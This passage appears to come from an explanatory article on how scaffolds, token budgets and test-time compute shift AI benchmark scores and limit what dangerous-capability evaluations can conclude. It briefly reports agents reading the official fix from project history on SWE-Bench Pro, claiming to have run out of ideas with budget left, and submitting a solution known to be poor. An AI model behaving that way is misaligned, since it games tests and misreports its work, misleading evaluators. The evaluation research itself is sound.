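| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The headline figures come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap is smallest at max effort and largest at low effort. Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than at max effort in the Standard one, so retaining earlier reasoning seems to have mattered more than reasoning more at each move. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, costing about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. However, neither organisation published separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

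ARC Prize uses Astra's 62.7% score on the Standard harness for comparisons with other models, because that harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The technology site TNW did this too, then corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The proper comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a huge improvement.

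The 99.9% score instead measures how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. Someone who wants to know whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game should give this figure more weight, because any developer who pays for OpenAI's service can turn those features on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all users, provided that the settings and costs are clear.

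The Standard harness is the same for all models, but it may not suit them equally well. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing that reasoning could lower their scores more than it lowers those of a competitor's models. But the 99.9% doesn't show that OpenAI leads everyone else. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level.

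### Comparisons with the model held fixed

Forgetting lowers scores unusually sharply on ARC-AGI-3, so its 37-point gap may not be typical. Coding leaderboards also contain large gaps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. But leaderboard entries can differ in many ways besides the scaffold.

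The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is more systematic, because it often runs the same model in a general scaffold and in one specialised for the benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed its results for 18 models. On a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and file reading, it helped some models and hurt others. On most benchmarks, the models' ranking changed substantially with the scaffold.

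Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after controlling for cost and benchmark. I would give this ranking little weight, because most of the scaffolds appear on a single benchmark and the comparison depends on one general scaffold.

According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the leaderboard cost about $40,000 and still covered at most two scaffolds per benchmark, with one run for each combination. With single runs, some of the apparent differences between scaffolds are bound to be due to chance.

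Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and reran the same model in the same scaffold to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

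A single run could easily have led to a different conclusion. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other on the first run of the easier tasks. On the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. When Liu and Han combined the runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Some differences between scaffolds remained. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, probably in part because of the cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs of the 45 hardest tasks. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

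The adapter that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can matter more than the scaffold's design. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A low score in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore be due to a poor adapter.

Extra engineering often increases token use without solving more tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Liu and Han also cite a test of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, over which token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score.

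METR reached a similar result when it compared its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had optimised for their own models. The comparison used the tasks on which METR measures time horizons. In ReAct, the agent acts, reads the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

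METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how much of the difference was chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 in 2024 had also produced no significant gain.

One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that Claude Code and Codex usually work alongside a person, but no person takes part in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more for the user, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that its connections to both products were still rough and that small changes might have helped moderately.

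### Agents that stop too early

Researchers studying optimisation tasks in 2026 got much larger gains from simple changes. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write instructions for a smaller model that composed poems. A hidden judge scored the poems, and Claude had to work out the judge's preferences within a fixed budget of scored poems. When the budget was larger, Claude used a smaller share of it.

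Telling the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible made it learn more from each poem. For GPT-5.5, this raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale. The best combination also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh copy took over with the files and a summary from the previous copy. Together, the prompt and the handoffs roughly doubled the score at every budget.

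Cruder ways of making the agent continue worked badly. When the scaffold blocked final submissions until the agent had used 95% of its budget, the agent wasted the remainder by rescoring old attempts in large batches. When the scaffold only prompted it to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its budget left on average.

This is good evidence that an agent can stop well short of its best, but it comes from one kind of task with five judges. The prompt also gave the agent real information, because the researchers knew that high scores were possible. An evaluator testing for a new dangerous ability wouldn't know whether the task was feasible. Some of the gain from managing the agent's memory came from extra computation, since the agents used more tokens on each scored poem.

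### Whether stronger models need less help

On familiar bug-fixing tasks, scaffold gains seem to shrink as models get stronger, perhaps because a stronger model can recover by itself from a mangled file or a missing tool. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found from leaderboard results that the OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with a stronger model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a similar finding from another benchmark, that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold.

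This shrinkage is partly arithmetic, because scores can't exceed 100%. Suppose a better scaffold doubles the odds of success. A model that solves 50% of the tasks rises to 67%, a gain of 17 points, but a model that solves 95% gains only 2.4 points. Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 93% and 95% of Liu and Han's easier tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added at most 7 points.

On harder tasks, which leave more room for improvement, the pattern can reverse. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a richer scaffold, on ten models. On open-ended tasks such as writing a whole program, stronger models benefited from OpenCode, but weaker models couldn't use it reliably. Better tools and specialised helper agents gave the steadiest gains. Compressing the context sometimes lowered scores, although it was part of what helped on ARC-AGI-3. This may be because a short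 summary can hold a game's rules but leaves out details that a program depends on.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, recorded the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive before running the experiment. He tested five models in ReAct and two more structured scaffolds, one that wrote a plan before acting and one that also had a rater review the work. For the three Claude models, from weakest to strongest, the gaps between the best and worst scaffold were:

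| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held for the easier questions but not the harder ones. A richer scaffold could also lower scores. With the scaffold that planned first, Haiku scored 22.6% on the easier questions, 23 points below its best result when failed runs count as wrong.

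The 28-point gap for Opus may overstate the scaffold's effect. The table leaves out runs that hit a fault in Anthropic's service, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Some of the gap may also come from the tools, because ReAct, the worst scaffold for Opus on the harder questions, had different tools from the other two, including a web browser in place of a search tool.

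Starace's and Hu's teams both tested models with extended reasoning switched off. That may exaggerate the value of scaffolds that make a model plan, because a reasoning model can plan by itself. Liu and Han's results hint at this. When they switched off reasoning in one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the two richer scaffolds. They used only 45 tasks, so the difference could be partly chance.

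### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

Write S(m, h) for the score of model m in scaffold h. An evaluator who uses a common scaffold h₀ compares S(m, h₀) across models. An evaluator who looks for each model's best scaffold compares the maximum of S(m, h) over all the scaffolds tried. The two methods can rank the same models differently:

| | Minimal scaffold | Rich scaffold | Best score |
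|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Model B | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Model A is 10 points ahead in the minimal scaffold, and model B is 10 points ahead when each model uses its best scaffold. Both results are correct. The first is useful to a researcher who wants to compare the two models with everything else held fixed, or to a company that already uses the minimal scaffold. The second is useful to a regulator who wants to know what a determined user could do with model B.

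*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) accepts comparisons between models only if evaluators disclose the scaffold, and recommends either using one scaffold for all models or testing every model in every scaffold. The second option would reveal the reversal shown in the table, but each additional scaffold adds the cost of testing every model again.

Testing every model in the same scaffold can favour those trained with a similar one. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gains a similar advantage by developing Claude and Claude Code together, and Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their benchmarks. But on Liu and Han's coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about 2 points higher in Claude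 Code than in other scaffolds, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Testing several scaffolds and reporting the highest score tends to overstate performance, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good and each run varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the five scores will then be about 1.7 points too high on average. Running the winning scaffold again and reporting only the new score removes this bias.

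Even then, the result covers only the scaffolds the evaluator tried. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, go further and let a person step in when something incidental blocks the agent. Their agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, but needed one avoidable intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. A fully automatic test might have recorded a failure, even though the agent could do nearly all of the work and an attacker using it could have told it where the details were.

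## What more computation at test time changes

Even with the prompt, tools and scaffold fixed, a model's score depends on how much computation it may use on each task. This *test-time compute* can be used for longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts. Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a correct answer, but longer reasoning and more steps can help even when no one can.

### Reasoning, steps and attempts

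A model that reasons for longer writes more text for itself before it answers. Many developers let users control this through an effort setting. The model still gives a single answer, so nobody has to choose between candidate answers.

More steps help an agent that can learn from the results of its actions. In the invented hacking test, the agent runs an exploit, reads the error message and changes the exploit. The target has to respond to the agent's actions, but nobody has to grade them along the way. An agent writing a legal opinion gets no such response, however many steps it takes.

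With repeated attempts, the model starts from the beginning each time, and evaluators need a way to pick out the attempt that worked. For the hacking test, a script can check each attempt for the secret string. Where no such check exists, evaluators often take a majority vote, which works only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 5% of its attempts and the same wrong answer on 30%. In a hundred attempts, the right answer will almost certainly appear at least once but lose the vote to the wrong one.

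### From one task to a benchmark

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.05, ten attempts succeed at least once about 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts about 99% of the time.

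A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this formula over all its tasks, and p usually differs from task to task. Here are three benchmarks on which a model scores 5% with one attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 10% | 5% | 38% | 90% | 99% |
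| 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The single-attempt score is only the average of p, so an evaluator can't infer from it how high the score would go with more attempts. If these were hacking tests, an attacker who kept trying would eventually get into nearly every target on the first benchmark, but only half of those on the last.

Success rates also vary widely between problems in real benchmarks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open coding model up to 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. If every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The extra attempts would only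 help a programmer who had tests good enough to tell which fix works.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out why scores on whole benchmarks climb so slowly. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the chance of failing every attempt shrank exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. The average over the problems instead followed

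−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b).

They proved that this happens for large k when the number of tasks with a very small p follows a power law near zero. A few nearly impossible tasks then account for most of the remaining failures. In the evenly spread benchmark above, ten times as many attempts cut the failures from 10% to 1%.

They also suggest estimating the distribution of p first and calculating pass@k from it. On synthetic data, this estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly. But if a model never solves a task in the sampled attempts, p for that task could be tiny or exactly zero. The method relies on the assumed shape of the distribution to estimate how p varies among such tasks, and these tasks determine whether the curve approaches 100% or stops at 50%.

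The benefit of extra attempts also depends on the model's training. Krajewski and colleagues extended their scaling law to

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k,

where Q is now pass@k and C is training compute. The last term lets the effect of k vary with C. On the programming problems in HumanEval, −log Q fell faster with extra attempts for models with more training compute. A developer therefore can't measure the benefit of a hundred attempts on a small model and expect the same benefit for a large one.

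### Scores as the token budget grows

Agents can use a larger budget in several of these ways at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much this raised the scores of six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the tests. The scaffold summarised long transcripts so that the models could continue, and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each submission was correct.

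The gains below are averages over the six models, counted from the top of the range where the usual limit varies:

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | AISI's limit | Average gain | Still rising at AISI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some models |
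| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One model without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The small gain on Terminal-Bench is partly due to the starting point. In a summary for general readers, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

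A curve also needs only a small gain to count as "still rising". McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it is gaining less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the limit, judged from the last doubling, so a gain of just over 0.3 points in that doubling counts as rising. Each Terminal-Bench curve summarises 430 runs, so two additional successes during the last doubling are enough.

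The evidence for hacking tasks is stronger. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, carried out alongside similar tests by the company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled:

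success rate ≈ a + b·log₂(tokens).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If that rate held, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to succeed 60% of the time.

In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving on a set of 71 hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest model at a low score and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at a high one. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

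Long tasks probably suffer most from a tight limit. Across hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. That rises much faster than the fitted exponent allows, so the rule and the fit can't both be right.)

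The token budget has a large effect on measured time horizons. AISI estimated that one recent model completes hacking tasks around 40 minutes long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks around 4 hours long with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to compare models over time because, without it, the best models succeed so often that the test can't determine their time horizons.

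### Feedback and the choice between one run and ten

How the model uses the tokens matters as well as how many it gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. The difference was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks.

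Even the runs without feedback used the answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When the researchers marked only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting any correct submission is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see when an exploit has worked, but less reasonable for medical advice, where a patient would have to choose between the answers.

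The researchers also calculated the scores they would get by dividing the full budget into ten shorter runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench. Short runs are often enough to answer a question, but an agent that has to build something may run out of tokens before it finishes. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

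In AISI's experiment, newer models generally gained less from splitting one budget across ten runs. This does not contradict Krajewski and colleagues' finding that models with more training compute gain more from extra attempts, because each attempt in their experiment added to the total computation.

### When longer reasoning lowers the score

AISI's curves can't fall even if extra computation does harm, because a correct submission still counts if the model later changes its answer. Comparing long runs with short ones doesn't reveal whether extra computation does harm either. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which tests AI agents on accounting tasks, reports that models scored higher when their budget was raised. Within any one budget, however, they scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, presumably because those tasks were harder.

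Evaluators have to run the same task with different amounts of reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, did this with questions designed to distract. One kind mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. When the researchers asked it to reason longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant probabilities and to about 80% with irrelevant code.

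The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers per question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This result is weaker evidence that reasoning caused the mistakes, because a confused model may write more. The steep fall also disappeared when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

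The effect varied by model and task. On the questions with irrelevant code, OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning, at least when the researchers controlled the amount. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Longer reasoning led some models to base predictions of students' grades on misleading details, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. The study tested 2025 models on deliberately awkward questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. It still shows that evaluators can't assume the highest reasoning setting gives the highest score.

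Small reversals between settings are much weaker evidence that extra computation does harm. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 command-line tasks. At extra high effort, the model solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved, but it had only one run per task at each setting. With four runs per task on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as chance would produce.

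A higher score with more computation can also be misleading. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, agents could find the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort dropped from 77% to 59%, so part of its original score had come from finding the answers.

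### Why models change rank

A model's score is incomplete without the budget used to get it, so the full result is a curve S(B), the score at each budget B. Two models' curves can cross. Suppose model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains 3 points each time the budget doubles, while model B scores 30% with the same budget and gains 6 points per doubling. The scores are equal at about 10 million tokens, and at 50 million model B scores 64% and model A scores 57%.

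Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, observed such a reversal among four open models. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% when answers were limited to 256 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 92%. The models are small and the limits tiny by the standards of agent tests, but the differences are well beyond chance.

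Some changes in rank come mainly from unfinished answers. In the same experiment, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest overall on a set of competition mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems where all four models finished their answers. The overall ranking is more useful to someone who has to keep to the limit, while an evaluator who wants to know what the models could do with more tokens should raise the limit.

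Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that up to 19% of a model's finished answers on a benchmark went from right to wrong at some higher output limit, which they call overthinking. That explanation is doubtful. They had turned off random sampling, and as they describe the experiment, the limit only cut off the output, so a finished answer should be the same under a higher limit. Small variations in how the models ran are a more likely cause.

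The ranking can also depend on whether an evaluator measures the budget in tokens or money. If model B's tokens cost five times as much as model A's, B doesn't catch up until the budget is large enough to buy about 250 million of A's tokens. *APEX-Accounting* set its limits in dollars, and the smaller budgets most disadvantaged models with expensive tokens, such as Claude Fable 5. Above $10 per task the limit mattered less, and with $50 available, models spent only 65% of it on average.

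The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* deals with this by reporting cost next to accuracy and marking the agents that are most accurate for their cost. *cua-speedrun* (2026) does the same for agents that operate a computer. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 59.9% at $2.91 per task, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at minimal effort scored 34.0% at about $0.39. Both were among the most accurate for their cost, so neither is strictly better. GPT-6 Astra at high effort cost $7.39 per task.

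More reasoning doesn't always cost more. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every reasoning setting. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, partly because the agent took almost twice as many steps. But the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning turned off as at low effort, because it took about 22 steps instead of 5.

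For hacking tests, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of attempts with a limit of $2, 20% with $10 and 30% with $40. If every attempt uses its full budget, the cost per success is $100, $50 and $133 respectively. On their difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased. The $10 limit would be the best value for an attacker with many targets, but an attacker who cares about one target might pay for the $40 limit. It is therefore not safe to stop testing at the budget with the lowest cost per success.

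Some of the cost can also have little to do with ability. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the agent that published an iPhone app. Developing the app took only $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

Sun and colleagues started the effort setting at its lowest level and raised it only after a check showed that the model had failed. This method solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. But it gave the model another attempt at every task it had failed, so some of the benefit probably came from repetition. The method also needs a reliable check, which a user with an open-ended task may not have.

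## What one test result allows an evaluator to conclude

In the invented hacking test, the agent broke into 80 of the 200 targets and failed on the other 120. The prompt, scaffold and token budget affected both numbers, but the successes are much stronger evidence of what the agent can do than the failures are of what it can't.

Each success shows that the model can break into that target with that scaffold and budget, and later discoveries about better scaffolds won't change this. But the test has to be sound. If the secret string was also in a public file, the agent may have copied it from there. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a result can also overstate what an agent did by itself if the researchers don't record where people helped. One success also reveals little about reliability. It barely rules out a success rate as low as 5%, because an agent with that rate would still succeed on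 its first attempt one time in twenty.

A failed test shows only that the model failed with the setup used. When METR tested GPT-4 in 2024, two open-source agents running the model did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple agent running the same model. An evaluator who had tried only those two would have underestimated GPT-4's capabilities, even with perfect grading.

Write S for the score the evaluator obtained, and S* for the best score anyone could get from the model under the conditions that matter, for example with a month of work and $10,000 of computation. The elicitation gap is S* − S. In a sound test, S is a lower bound on S*, apart from sampling error. To conclude that a model is below a danger threshold, the evaluator needs an upper bound:

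S + sampling error + largest plausible elicitation gap < threshold.

If the agent scores 40% with a sampling error of 7 points, the evaluator can conclude that it is below a 50% threshold only by showing that nobody could raise the score by more than 3 points. Adding tasks would reduce the sampling error but not the amount by which someone could raise the score. Even if the agent had opened none of the 200 targets, the evaluator could conclude only that its success rate in that setup was probably below 1.5%.

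### Estimating the elicitation gap

Evaluators can estimate the gap by reading the transcripts of failed runs. In its guidelines for testing dangerous autonomous abilities, METR asks evaluators to find failures that would be easy to fix and correct them during the test. METR hopes a small, experienced team could do this within a month.

Suppose 24 of the 120 failed runs ended because of something incidental, such as a crashed tool. Counting all 24 as successes would raise the score to 52%, above the threshold. Fixing the tool and repeating those runs is more informative. If the agent then opens 10 of the 24 targets, the score is 45%.

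METR acknowledges that this method's estimate will be too high if the evaluator excuses a failure that reflects a real limitation, and too low if the model has a weakness that further training would easily remove but that never shows up as a specific mistake. For instance, if an agent always tries the most obvious attack and then gives up, the transcript contains no specific mistake for the evaluator to correct.

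Evaluators can also keep increasing the effort until the score stops rising. METR's GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. But a plateau limits only how much higher the score could go with more of whatever the evaluator varied, and more tokens would not have revealed what a better scaffold or more fine-tuning could do. The plateau also applies only to the model tested. AISI later found newer models still improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens.

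Neither method gives a strict upper bound, because nobody can test a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much enhancements usually improve performance, so that evaluators can allow for them.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a knowledge quiz may be very different achievements. To compare enhancements across tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve the score by the same amount. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score, then

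compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

They divided enhancements into five kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator or a web browser |
| Prompting | Showing worked examples, or asking for step-by-step reasoning |
| Scaffolding | A program that splits a task between copies of the model |
| Solution choice | Generating many answers and picking one |
| Data | Producing better examples for fine-tuning |

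Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments themselves. In one paper, the enhancement was a verifier, a second model that rated 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and picked the best. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger model had used an estimated 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 26. Where they couldn't find such a pair, they used a near match as a rough estimate or fitted a curve.

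Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, but some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model afterwards. With the verifier, for example, each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

These numbers could be too low or too high. Many are lower bounds, but Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain they could find on each benchmark, and researchers who propose a technique tend to test it where it works well.

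A second estimate for step-by-step reasoning shows how much the choice of models matters. Results from Google's PaLM models suggested a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. But the largest PaLM model had trained on too little text for its size, so the results understated the benefit of extra compute. In another family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, most of which also involved less mathematics. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the gain couldn't be meaningfully calculated.

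### One scaffold, many possible gains

The curve −log Q = A/C^α that passes through an accuracy of 0.30 at 10²¹ FLOP and 0.50 at 10²² FLOP has α = 0.24. Suppose a better scaffold lifts the larger model's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60. Then

compute-equivalent gain = (log 0.50 / log 0.60)^(1/α) = (0.693/0.511)^(1/0.24) ≈ 3.6.

A model without the scaffold would need about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP to do as well. On the same curve, a lift of ten points is worth a different factor at each starting score:

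| Accuracy before and after | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 3.6 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 23 |

The gain also depends on how much compute helps with the task. On a benchmark where ten times the compute raises accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.55, a scaffold that raises it from 0.50 to 0.60 has a gain of about 116. The gain is larger there because compute helps much less, even though the scaffold is no more useful.

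Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers. Using fitted lines, they estimated that the fine-tuning produced a gain of 1,700 on MATH and 5 on the easier GSM8K, but they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. For many agent tasks, no meaningful gain can be calculated, because a model without a scaffold can't run commands no matter how much compute was used to train it.

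The choice of formula for the curve matters more as the improvement grows. An increase from 0.50 to 0.70 is a gain of 16 on the curve above, but on a sigmoid through the same two points it is a gain of 10 if the ceiling is 1 and 25 if the ceiling is 0.8. Sampling error also makes the gain uncertain. If the 0.60 comes from a test with 200 tasks, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.67, and the gain anywhere from 1.4 to 10. Costa found no public estimate of training compute for most closed models, so outsiders can't calculate the gain for them.

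### Why gains from several enhancements don't multiply

Suppose two new scaffold features each raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 when used alone, which corresponds to a gain of 3.6 on the curve. Multiplying the two gains gives about 13, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.69. But if one feature makes the agent check its own answer and the other has a second model check it, they may catch the same mistakes. If they do, using both features would still give an accuracy of 0.60 and a combined gain of 3.6.

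The combined gain could also exceed 13. If an agent gives up early and also ruins every file it edits, a file-editing tool or a prompt to keep going does little alone, but the two together might help a great deal.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish as enhancements are combined, because ten enhancements with a gain of 5 each would otherwise produce a total gain of almost 10 million. They had too little data to test this, but the programming model AlphaCode provides one example. Its developers added six techniques one at a time to a version with 1 billion parameters, and the share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six steps slightly lowered the score, and the fourth and fifth steps account for the whole net improvement. The same techniques might have appeared to contribute different amounts if they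 had been added in a different order.

The value of a single enhancement also varies by test. Adding a majority vote to fine-tuning raised Minerva's estimated gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, but from 5 to 12 on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU.

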